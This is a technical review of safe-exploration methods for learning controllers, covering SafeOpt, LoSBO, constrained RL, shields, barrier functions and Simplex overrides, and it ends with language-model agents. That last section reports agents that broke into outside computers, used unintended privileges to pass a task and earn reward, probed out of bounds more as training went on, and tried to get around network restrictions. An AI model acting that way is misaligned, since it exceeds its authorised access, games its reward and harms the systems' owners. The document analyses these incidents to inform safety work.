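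At 20°C the margin is 6, so the learner may move 6/2 = 3 degrees, to 23. The margin there is 3, which allows another 1.5 degrees, to 24.5. The next step is 0.75, to 25.25. Each step covers half the remaining distance, so after n steps the set-point is 26 − 6/2ⁿ, which is always below 26. If the learner could measure the margin only to within 0.5, the set-point would approach 25.5.

Now suppose the margin falls by 1 per degree up to 22°C but by 5 per degree above that, perhaps because the fans have reached full speed. At 20°C the learner measures the same margin of 6 and takes the same first step to 23°C. But the margin is 4 at 22°C and −1 at 23°C, so the first step is unsafe.

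More measurements between 20 and 22°C would not have helped, because they would all have fit a slope of 1. A learner moving half a degree at a time would have had a warning at 22.5°C, where the margin is still 1.5 but has dropped by 2.5 in half a degree. With the correct bound of 5, the learner would have gone to 21.2, 22.16 and then 22.8°C, where the margin reaches zero.

One alternative is to leave out L and certify a setting only if its own confidence interval lies above the threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) modifies SafeOpt in this way to tune the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft. In the cooling example, with intervals of two standard deviations and the kernel described earlier, the first measurement certifies set-points only up to about 20.9, so the learner does not jump to 23. But if the engineer sets the kernel's length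 scale to 10°C instead of 2, the same measurement certifies 23, because the method now relies on the kernel for the assumption that L used to express. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) warns that safety depends heavily on such kernel settings, and cites work from 2019 in which wrong settings led to violations.

### Safe regions the learner cannot reach

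SafeOpt can miss the best setting even when all its assumptions are correct. For example, a pump might run safely below 40 Hz and above 50 Hz but shake itself apart in between. A learner that starts at 30 Hz can never certify 55 Hz as safe, however efficient that speed is, because every route there passes through unsafe speeds. The learner also cannot cross a stretch of safe settings if their safety margin is smaller than ε, the accuracy to which it can measure.

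Sui and colleagues therefore measure SafeOpt's success against the best setting reachable from the seed set, since no algorithm that can only learn f to within ε could certify anything further away. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids the problem by requiring more of the seed set. An engineer who knows that 55 Hz is safe could add it as a second starting point, but the learner cannot safely discover this by itself.

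### GoOSE: learning only what the goal requires

SafeOpt also spends trials on settings that are safe but poor. In the cooling example, it may explore from 20 down to 17°C and below, although colder settings waste energy. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for expanding the safe set in all directions, including those already known to be poor. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) introduced StageOpt, which expands the safe set first and then looks for the best setting, but it still has to learn about the safe set's whole boundary.

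*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposed GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), an add-on for optimisers that do not account for safety. The optimiser suggests a setting, and GoOSE allows the trial only if that setting is in the pessimistic safe set, which it certifies with lower bounds, as SafeOpt does. Otherwise, GoOSE tries safe settings that could help to certify the suggestion.

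GoOSE also keeps an optimistic safe set, made up of the settings that could still turn out to be safe. A setting x belongs to it if, for some z already in the set,

u_t(z) − L d(z, x) − ε ≥ 0,

where the safety threshold is zero. The optimiser may make suggestions only from this set. If new measurements push a suggestion out of it, GoOSE abandons that suggestion and asks the optimiser for another. A cooling controller would therefore investigate 24°C if the optimiser suggested it, and would have no reason to certify 15°C.

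The method also covers systems in which one action determines which others are possible next. SafeOpt assumes that a trial leaves the machine's state unchanged, which is reasonable when tuning a controller gain but not when a robot is crossing a slope. GoOSE requires a safe route to each new state and a safe route back. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses similar pessimistic and optimistic sets where the environment is partly random.

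Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on simulated Mars rover journeys, with real terrain maps and a slope limit of 25°. GoOSE found its first safe path with 30% of the measurements needed by an earlier method that explored without a goal, and its exploration cost was 12.7% of that method's. A third method had an exploration cost of only 0.7% of the earlier method's, but it took much more computing time and was not guaranteed to find a path even if one existed.

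GoOSE has a safety theorem much like SafeOpt's, but the tests did not meet its conditions. Turchetta and colleagues used a fixed interval of three standard deviations because the width required by the theorem made exploration less efficient. They say the fixed width is safe in practice, but the theorem does not show this. They also left out the Lipschitz constant L because it is hard to estimate for an unknown function.

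### The critique of the confidence bounds

The intervals in the original SafeOpt theorem are too wide to be useful. Its formula is

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ),

where B limits how large and irregular f can be, and γ_t measures how much t trials could reveal about it. With δ = 0.01 and γ_t as low as 1, β_t is already about 99,000 at the tenth trial. The interval then extends more than 300 standard deviations in each direction, so it would certify hardly any setting.

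In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, typically two, three or four standard deviations. The rule of thumb makes the algorithm usable but removes its safety guarantee.

They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions, running each algorithm 10,000 times per function. SafeOpt used either a fixed width of two standard deviations or a more recent formula, in which the multiplier of σ is

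‖f‖_k + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K_t/λ)/δ)).

R describes the strength of the noise. ‖f‖_k is the function's norm, a number that is larger for functions that are bigger or more irregular. The algorithm received either the true norm, which was 10, a lower value or a higher one. The comparison also included LoSBO, the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
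|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The figure of 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 comes from the worst function, and the average is much lower. The worst case still matters because an engineer with one real machine does not know which kind of function it has and cannot adjust the interval after the first accident. Choosing a very high norm is not a good solution, because the table shows that with the norm set to 20, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials but never started in two thirds of runs.

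Fiedler and colleagues consider the norm the deeper problem. Mathematicians understand it well in theory, but there is no known way to calculate a number for it from what an engineer knows about a realistic machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical bound on this norm.

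This criticism matters most when a single violation is unacceptable. If a robot can fall over without damage, a few falls may be worth it for faster learning, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest using a different kind of algorithm in such cases.

### Replacements for the norm

LoSBO removes both the norm and the Gaussian process from the safety test. After a measurement y at setting x, it certifies every x′ for which

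y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among safe settings, but a poor model there only slows the search.

The remaining difficulty is knowing L. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. In the cooling example, LoSBO with L = 2 would also step to 23°C and break the limit. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can at least understand and discuss a maximum rate of change. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) claims that L is known in many cases, while *Transductive Active Learning* says it typically is not. Both may be right about different machines. Physics may limit how fast a tank can warm up, but it gives no similar limit on how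 much a new controller gain changes a car's path.

Another response is to keep the norm but estimate it from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) also does. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate many random functions that fit the measurements so far and use their norms to calculate a value that should exceed the true norm. They prove that their algorithm is safe with high probability, and report applying it to a real inverted pendulum. The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. A machine whose true function bends more sharply than the random ones would violate this assumption, and measurements taken before the bend might not reveal it.

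*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derives new uncertainty bounds for a SafeOpt-style safe set, still starting from settings known to be safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) instead changes the width of the intervals after each trial. It updates a running quantity a by the rule

a ← a + η(v − α),

where v is 1 if the trial broke the limit and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The quantity stays level on average only if violations occur at the rate α. This could suit a limit that tolerates occasional violations, but it gives no protection against a catastrophe, because the correction that follows a violation comes too late.

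Evidence from real machines is harder to find. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* describes using a method based on LoSBO to tune the steering and tracking controller of a real test vehicle, and presents this as the first use of such a method on a safety-critical real-world problem. It also mentions an earlier trial on a race car that tuned only one parameter and still reported some safety violations.

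### Many parameters

SafeOpt checks every combination of parameter values on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. With 50 values per parameter, three parameters give 125,000 combinations. The commercial cooling plants had 12 parameters, which would give about 2.4 × 10²⁰ combinations.

*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes a version that replaces the grid with swarms of candidate points, but Fiedler and colleagues note that this version's safety guarantee is only heuristic. They propose extending LoSBO instead. Each measurement y shows that all settings within a distance (y − E − h)/L of the measured one are safe. An ordinary optimiser can search these regions without a grid, and the safety guarantee still holds.

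This solves the computing problem, but the machine may still need a great many trials. If one trial certifies half the range of each parameter, it covers half of all settings when there is one parameter, but only 1 in 4,096 when there are 12. A learner on a real plant will therefore usually stay in a small part of the safe region, unless somebody already knows which few parameters matter.

### SCOPE and computer systems

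Computers are a difficult case because the same hardware settings can be safe for one program and unsafe for another. In *SCOPE*, Kim, Pervaiz and colleagues (2022) studied servers that must finish their work quickly without exceeding a power limit. They found settings that kept one data-processing program within the limit for its whole run, then used them for a second program, which broke the limit 32 times in 190 seconds. The second program finished in 142 seconds without breaking the limit when it ran with settings chosen for it. Even the same program broke the limit 20 times when it received different data of the same size.

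SCOPE, their resource manager, therefore does not assume a known maximum slope. Kim and colleagues argue that power use can change dramatically from one second to the next, so no such bound holds. (Strictly, a jump under unchanged settings means that power depends on something besides the settings, which a larger L would not fix.) SCOPE works in a repeated cycle:

1. It measures power and progress every second, and stops measuring early if power exceeds the limit.
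2. It considers only untried settings within a fixed distance of the most recent safe one.
3. It predicts their power use from the data so far and keeps those with predictions below the limit.
4. It switches to the setting with the best predicted performance. If no setting passes, it chooses the one with the safest prediction.

SCOPE still assumes that nearby settings usually behave alike, but it does not quantify this similarity and offers no safety guarantee. In the third step, it compares the prediction directly with the limit, with no margin for uncertainty. The short steps are meant to make violations rare and small.

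Kim and colleagues ran 12 programs on five real servers, with 1,920 possible hardware settings and several power limits. StageOpt exceeded the limit 11.93 times as often as SCOPE, and the programs took slightly longer to run under it. The power limiter built into Intel's processors exceeded the limit 54.1 times as often as SCOPE, but some limits were lower than it could reach with the controls it had. SCOPE almost never exceeded the limit, which is acceptable for servers that can tolerate brief, small overloads.

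SCOPE without its distance rule broke the limit only 1.38 times as often as the full version, which was still far better than StageOpt. The test therefore does not show that abandoning the smoothness assumption caused most of the improvement over StageOpt. A likely reason for the improvement is that both versions of SCOPE keep learning from new measurements, while StageOpt stops updating its safe set after the first stage.

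### When the machine changes

SafeOpt has a weakness similar to StageOpt's because it assumes that f doesn't change. It never removes a setting from the safe set, and its lower bounds can only rise. Suppose the cooling controller certifies 24.5°C in spring, when the true margin is 26 − x. By late summer, dirt in the equipment has reduced the margin to 24 − x. The margin at 24.5°C is now −0.5, but the setting remains in the safe set.

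One remedy is to add the changing conditions to the model as inputs. SCOPE includes the program and features of its data in each configuration, and a cooling controller could do the same with outdoor temperature and the time since the last cleaning. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought to measure, and each added input makes the space larger.

A learner can also discard its old measurements and start again, but it needs a new setting known to be safe under the changed conditions. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with minimal hardware resources when power is the concern. A cooling plant can return to a cold set-point if the dirty equipment can still reach it.

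## Constraints and automatic overrides during learning

SafeOpt and related methods certify settings one at a time, which is practical for a handful of parameters that stay fixed during each trial. A reinforcement-learning policy can be a neural network with thousands of weights, and it may choose a new action every few milliseconds. Engineers cannot certify every action of such a policy in advance. They can instead penalise unsafe behaviour so that the learner is trained to avoid it, or place a program between the learner and the machine to replace dangerous actions before they take effect.

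### A budget for unsafe behaviour

The simplest way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but someone has to choose the penalty. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) penalised simulated vehicles for coming close to a wall and tried six widths for the penalty zone. A significant share of test runs still ended in a violation at every width, and the best width varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

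A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the designer state the limit directly. Each step earns a reward r and also incurs a cost c, which might be 1 if the water is too warm and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a budget d for the total cost. In the version that Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, describe as the most widely adopted, the learner looks for the policy π that maximises

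V^π(s) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)]

while keeping

C^π(s) = E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

for every starting state s. E stands for the average over everything that chance can affect, and γ is the discount factor. The constraint therefore applies to an expected total. It does not forbid any particular violation.

Many algorithms solve this problem with the Lagrangian method, which treats safety as something with an adjustable price λ. The learner improves its policy to increase

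V^π − λ(C^π − d),

and after each round the algorithm updates the price by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C^π − d)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. If the policy exceeds the budget, violations become more expensive, and if it stays below the budget, they become cheaper.

To see what this permits, suppose a cooling controller can run warm or cold in each of the day's 288 steps. A warm step saves one unit of energy and breaks the temperature limit once. The budget is 3 violations a day, and η is 0.001. For simplicity, assume there is no discounting and the controller finds the best policy for the current price every morning.

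The penalty per violation starts at 0, and the controller does better by running warm as long as the penalty is below 1. On day 1 it therefore breaks the limit 288 times, which raises the penalty by 0.001 × (288 − 3) = 0.285. After three more days like this the penalty is 1.14, so on day 5 the controller runs cold. Each cold day lowers the penalty by 0.003, and after 47 of them it has fallen to 0.999, so the controller runs warm again. From then on it runs warm one day in 96. The long-run average is 288/96 = 3 violations a day, exactly the permitted number, but all 288 violations in each 96-day cycle happen on a single day.

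Real learners change their policies more gradually, so their swings are usually smaller. A higher starting penalty or a larger η would also shorten the first run of warm days. But if the penalty is too low, only violations can raise it. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, point out that Lagrangian methods can eventually produce a safe policy but guarantee nothing about the policies that come before it. Other algorithms, such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO), try to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. These algorithms need more computation, and Dalal and colleagues note that CPO still keeps to the limit only in expectation.

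### Violations in benchmark training

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing these methods, such as steering a simulated robot past hazards to a goal. Early work focused on whether the finished policy met the budget. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) presented their agent, which relied on an override, as the first in Safety Gym with a guarantee of zero violations.

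The CRAX benchmark shows that a learning system can meet a safety budget at the end of training after exceeding it earlier. Tomilin and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks for 500 million steps each, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. For four constrained methods on the easiest level, they also measured how far the cost exceeded the budget over the whole of training. In one task, a humanoid must walk forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods met the budget at the end of training on this task, but three had exceeded it along the way. With P3O, the average excess over the whole run was larger than the budget itself. Each control step lasts 0.015 seconds, so a real robot would need about 87 days of continuous walking to collect the same experience.

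The fourth method, FOCOPS, never exceeded the budget on this task, but it barely learned the task either. P3O learned fastest on average across the eight tasks and also violated the limits most. A variant of the Lagrangian method did somewhat better than the original, violating the limits less on every task where either version exceeded them. It sets the penalty using the size of the excess, its accumulated total and its rate of change, which damps the swings. All four methods noticeably violated the limits in two of the navigation tasks because, as Tomilin and colleagues explain, the robot must first discover which behaviour is unsafe.

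*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of industrial planning tasks, includes one with limits on inventory and equipment use. It reports that several methods quickly reduced inventory violations to a minimum on this task, while one Lagrangian method kept the highest violation rate. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most of the algorithms it tested had difficulty reaching a consistently safe policy because they oscillated near the constraint limit.

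Some safety measures leave out part of the danger. *CSPO* (2026) reports how often a method exceeds the budget and how quickly it recovers, but its count of how often excludes the first 30% of training, when policies are often the least safe. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports violations in test episodes run after each training update, and their number may differ from the number during training itself. Anyone planning to train on a real machine needs a full count of violations from the first step, including any that occur while collecting data before learning begins.

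### A learned safety layer

An override can prevent violations while the learner is still incompetent, if it knows enough about the machine. Dalal and colleagues designed one that needs only sensor readings of the dangerous quantities, a limit for each, and records of what single actions did to them. From the records, a small neural network learns how sensitive each reading is to each part of the action. The model is

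c′ ≈ c + gᵀa.

Here c is the present reading, c′ the next one, a the action, and g the list of sensitivities in the present state. If the predicted reading exceeds the limit C, the safety layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the prediction back to the limit:

a* = a − λg, with λ = max(0, (c + gᵀa − C) / gᵀg).

Suppose the water is at 44°F and the limit is 45. The learner proposes to raise the chiller's set-point by 1.5 units and slow the pumps by 0.5, and the sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.6. The predicted temperature is 44 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 45.5. Since gᵀg is 1, λ is 0.5, and the layer changes the action to 1.1 and 0.2, which lowers the predicted temperature to exactly 45. This keeps most of the proposed change, and the calculation takes three lines of code.

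Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, and trained ten copies of the learner on each. They ran test episodes after each training episode, and none ended in a violation. The learners also improved much faster with the layer. In the spaceship tasks, they found a good policy only with the layer, because without it they kept hitting the walls before reaching the target.

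These results do not account for the risk of collecting the data. The sensitivities came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and an episode ended whenever the vehicle broke a limit. On a real machine, somebody would have to collect comparable data without doing damage. Ordinary operating logs may not be enough, because Dalal and colleagues found that varied actions mattered more than accurate predictions on the logged data. Logs from the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues studied lacked this variety because the old rules had held many settings constant.

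The layer also predicts only one step ahead. A heavy object moving towards a wall may be impossible to stop in time once the next reading is due to cross the limit, so Dalal and colleagues set the limits some distance inside the true ones. The formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time, which may not be true in a plant with limits on both temperature and pressure. If no sensor measures the danger, the layer cannot predict it, and an alternative is a blocker trained on human decisions.

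### Shields built from a model

A shield checks further ahead by using a model of everything the machine and its surroundings could do. The designer may write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows". A program then finds the states from which the machine can always meet the requirement, whatever the model allows the surroundings to do. During learning, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

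For example, suppose a tank holds 100 litres, water flows in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve takes 3 seconds to close, letting in up to 6 more litres. If the shield checks once a second, it can leave the valve open at 92 litres, because the level will be at most 94 at the next check and at most 100 after closing. At 93 litres it must start to close the valve, even though the tank is still 7 litres short of full. The shield will always prevent an overflow as long as its model is correct. If the flow is really 3 litres a second, leaving the valve open at 92 litres can bring the level to 104.

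Thumm and colleagues built a shield for robots that move among people and other obstacles. It needs the robot's equations of motion, bounds on how fast obstacles can move, bounds on measurement errors and delays, and a state that is always safe, such as a complete stop. At every time step it works as follows:

1. It plans one short step of the movement that the learner wants, followed by an emergency stop.
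2. It calculates all the space that the robot could occupy during that plan, and all the space that the obstacles could occupy.
3. If the two never overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the last emergency stop that passed the check.

The robot starts in a safe state and always has a verified stop available, so the safety guarantee holds at every step. The method prevented all collisions in the Safety Gym tasks.

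The shield could not prevent every kind of violation. In one task the robot had to press the correct button, but a button could become the wrong one as the robot touched it, so standing still was not always safe. Thumm and colleagues therefore left the buttons out of the shield. They also gave the shield the exact positions of the obstacles, because the simulated robot's sensors could not detect objects hidden behind nearer ones. A shield can handle hidden objects by assuming that something may come out from behind any obstacle, but this restricts the robot more.

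### Barrier functions

The tank's shield allows free movement until the last moment at which it can still act. A control barrier function slows the approach to the limit much earlier. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive when state x is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a machine whose state changes as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, every action must satisfy

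∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −κ h(x).

The left side is the rate at which the margin h changes, and κ is a positive number. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the model is correct and the machine starts safe, h never becomes negative as long as the inequality holds. The override replaces the learner's action with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality, much as the safety layer does.

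In a cooling plant that acts in steps, the rule might let the margin shrink by at most 20% per step. If the limit is 45°F and the water is at 40°F, the margin is 5 degrees, so the water may warm by 1 degree in the next step. At 44°F it may warm by only 0.2 degrees, whereas the safety layer would allow the whole remaining degree in one step.

Finding a suitable h is the hard part. For a car approaching a wall at speed v, D − v²/(2b) is a better choice than the distance to the wall, D, because the brakes can't change the distance immediately. This formula gives the distance left over after braking to a stop at rate b. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so at 50 metres from the wall it has a margin of 10 metres. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, it needs 80 metres, and no action at that point can prevent the crash. A learner may also have to estimate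 f and g from data. *CAPSULE* trains several networks in advance to predict motion in this form, and reports far fewer violations than rival methods but doesn't claim to eliminate them.

*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines barrier functions with a deep learner. The method gives a lower bound on the probability of safety, but the learner still broke limits during training, mostly early on. A narrower safe set led to more violations and longer training because the learner had more ways to leave it, so a stricter limit does not by itself make learning safer.

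### Handing over to a trusted controller

When nobody can model a complex learner well enough to correct its individual actions, the machine can switch to a different controller. Control engineers call this a Simplex arrangement. It pairs an advanced controller that performs well, which can be a neural network that nobody understands, with a simple controller that engineers trust, even if it is inefficient. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover.

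Dalal and colleagues describe this arrangement as a common backup in production systems, where a conservative controller takes over near the limits and runs until the system is well away from them. The commercial cooling plants did much the same by returning to their old rules. A Simplex monitor switches controllers automatically. The X-15's pilot could also have disengaged the adaptive controller, but he had to recognise the need himself during an emergency.

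Deciding when to switch is the hard part. Suppose the water can warm by 0.1°F a minute and the trusted controller takes 15 minutes to have any effect. The monitor must then switch by 43.5°F to keep the water from exceeding 45°F. If dirt in the equipment increases the delay to 25 minutes, the water can reach 46°F even if the monitor switches at 43.5°F. The trusted controller therefore needs regular testing too, especially if the learner performs so well that the controller rarely runs. An abrupt change of settings at the handover can also disturb the plant.

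### SAILR: comparing an action with the backup

A monitor that switches whenever the situation looks dangerous may switch when the backup is no safer. SAILR, the method that Wagener and colleagues propose, compares the two. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated risk of ending in an unsafe state if the system takes action a now and follows the backup policy μ afterwards. SAILR intervenes when

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

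where Q(s, μ) is the risk of following the backup immediately. The difference is called the advantage, although here a larger value is worse. If the backup's risk is 1% and the proposed action's is 4%, the action adds 3 percentage points and the backup takes over, provided that η is smaller than that. If the backup's risk is already 60% and the action's is 60.01%, SAILR can let the learner continue, because switching would hardly help.

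SAILR also treats an intervention as the end of the learner's episode, with a penalty of 1. The learner can then use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm and is meant to become safe enough to run without the override. The theory requires a backup that is safe with high probability from the usual starting state, but the backup need not be safe from every state or earn much reward.

For the system with the override switched on, Wagener and colleagues prove that the risk is at most

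Q(s₀, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ),

where s₀ is the starting state and σ measures how far the risk estimate can be too optimistic. The last term matters more than it first appears. With γ = 0.99, even a tolerance of η = 0.001 can add 10 percentage points to the bound, because many slightly riskier actions can follow one another. A tolerance of 0.01 makes the bound useless, since it then allows any risk up to 100%.

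SAILR produced orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than CPO and Lagrangian methods on a simulated two-legged runner. The runner had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. In one version, the override used a simple rule that predicted this height after the next action. This version had no violations during training, but its policy was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the override. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably rejected every available action in some states, so the learner could not discover a safe one. Versions that planned several steps ahead stayed safe without the override. A perfect record with an override running therefore doesn't show that the learner itself has become safe.

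The override also limits what the learner can discover. If the best policy passes through states where SAILR would intervene, the learner may never find it, and the guaranteed performance falls accordingly.

### When an override intervenes too often

Thumm and colleagues list sudden braking, high torques, and time lost recovering from a full stop among the effects of interventions on the machine. In a factory, people working near the robot may find such movements uncomfortable. If a person has to restart the machine after each stop, frequent interventions also take up supervision time that the override was supposed to save.

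*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person. Emergency interventions occurred in 2.5% of the learner's steps, and in up to 7.5% at the beginning of training. An episode could last 400 steps, so 2.5% would mean about ten interventions in a full-length episode.

The usual remedy is to penalise the learner for interventions, but the penalty was hard to calibrate. In a Safety Gym task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while with a penalty of 0.1 the robot put avoiding the shield above everything else and did the task badly. A constrained learner with a budget for interventions worked in some Safety Gym tasks but failed with the robot arm, even after extensive tuning.

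Thumm and colleagues instead checked each action for a likely emergency stop before starting it, and tried two ways of changing it:

- **Proactive replacement** samples random actions until one passes the check.
- **Proactive projection** looks for a nearby position that the robot can reach without a collision.

If neither search finds a suitable action, the robot takes a neutral one, such as not moving, and the shield remains in force. With the arm, both methods cut interventions about tenfold, to around 0.25% of steps. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. But projection worked much better than replacement in Safety Gym, where random replacement often failed to find a safe alternative. A trial on a real arm also showed smoother movements, but the intervention rates come from simulation with recorded human motion.

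Frequent stops early in training may still be acceptable if they prevent violations. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a method that plans ahead and aborts a run when it predicts danger. The method aborted many runs at first and fewer later, and had no violations. An ordinary learner broke the constraints in 4.6% of episodes, and a method designed to avoid irreversible actions broke them in 4.0%.

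### The layers in Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centres combined several of these overrides in a working industrial system. A program took direct control of the cooling in 2017, and in 2018 Gamble and Gao listed its eight safety mechanisms, which apply at different points in a five-minute cycle.

The program collects readings from thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how billions of possible actions would affect energy use and temperatures. It discards any action whose effects it cannot predict with enough confidence, then checks the best remaining actions against limits that the operators wrote. The program runs in Google's cloud, and when its instructions reach the data centre, the local control system checks them against its own limits.

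Once the action takes effect, the system monitors the plant for violations and keeps checking the connection between the cloud and the equipment. If it detects a violation, it automatically moves to a neutral state. The old rules are available as a backup, and the changeover is gradual to avoid a disturbance. Operators can also take control at any time. This is largely a Simplex arrangement with additional checks in front of it.

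Two checks are better than one if they fail for different reasons. If each misses 1% of unsafe actions and the failures are independent, only 1 unsafe action in 10,000 passes both. But if both checks depend on the same faulty temperature sensor, the rate may still be 1 in 100. Gamble and Gao describe how the safeguards were designed but do not report how often any of them intervened, so readers cannot compare their value.

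The reported savings rose from 12% at the launch of direct control to around 30% nine months later, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the additional data. Their measure, the energy needed per unit of cooling, accounts for changes in the cooling load but does not rule out effects of weather or maintenance. One operator was surprised that the program had learned to use cold winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

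DeepMind had announced larger savings for the earlier advisory version, a 40% reduction in the cooling bill, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) repeated a figure of around 40% for the systems concerned. Part of the difference may be due to the narrower range in which the later version could act, which Google planned to widen as the technology matured. Luo and colleagues measured smaller savings in two commercial buildings, but had better evidence for them. Those buildings and their old rules were different from the data centres', so the smaller savings do not show that savings in the data centres declined.

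## Exploration by language-model agents that use tools

The checks on Google's cooling program compared predicted temperatures with written limits. A language-model agent, by contrast, acts mostly through text, such as computer commands, messages to people and orders to shops, and no sensor measures how dangerous that text is. In July 2026, two large developers of language models disclosed that agents being tested had broken into other organisations' computers.

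### How these agents explore

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language-model agent works in a loop. The model receives the result of each step and then plans the next one, so the agent can try another approach when one fails. The paper uses words such as "plan" to describe the model's output, without implying a human-like mind.

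Much of the exploration happens earlier, in training. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, giving each possible continuation a probability and drawing one at random. In reinforcement learning it attempts the same task many times, and the attempts differ by chance. A common training rule compares the reward r_i of each attempt with the average of all n attempts,

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n)/n,

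and makes the choices in attempt i more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose seven out of eight attempts fail and score 0, while one succeeds and scores 1. The average is 0.125, so the successful attempt gets +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. This calculation doesn't depend on how the successful attempt got its score. If a broken tool makes the intended solution impossible, only an attempt that works around the problem can score, and training then strengthens that behaviour.

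OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent in training that had to publish a post on a test website with a particular update time, although the page offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had full rights over the machine, used them to change the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more frequent as training went on.

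A language model mostly tries actions that its earlier training makes plausible, whereas an ε-greedy system explores by choosing among all actions with equal probability. The language model therefore wastes little time on nonsensical actions, but it also tries plausible ways around a restriction far more often than random exploration would.

Agents also learn by trial and error within a single task, while their weights stay fixed, because the record of what has failed stays in the model's context. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that set out to publish a software package on a public registry. This required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. Working on real websites, the model looked for a free number, tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, and finally found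 an email provider that did not require a number.

An agent in an unfamiliar computer environment probes it by listing files, checking which services respond and testing what its account can do. Most of this is harmless, since a programmer does the same on a new machine. But on 8 May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training received a spreadsheet task that relied on online files it could not reach. After long reasoning, it tried and failed to get internet access through the package store, an internal server that supplied agents with software. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file.

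### Why commands have no numerical safe set

SafeOpt can certify a chiller setting of 44.1°F because 44.0 was safe and the two settings are close together. There is no similarly useful measure of distance between commands. On many computers, "rm -r /data/old" deletes one folder, while "rm -r /data /old", with one extra space, deletes all of /data. Two commands with no words in common can also have the same effect. Searching a grid is also infeasible, because a command of 20 word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms.

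The price alone does not determine whether an agent is allowed to make a purchase. A customer may have asked for a £4,000 server, while a second £40 order of printer paper may be a mistake.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define a task as

S = (G, I, 𝒜, B),

where G is the required outcome, I the conditions that must hold throughout, 𝒜 the set of authorised actions and B the budget. An agent completes the task acceptably only if it reaches G, keeps to I, and takes every one of its actions from 𝒜. Since 𝒜 belongs to the task, the same action can be authorised in one task and forbidden in the next.

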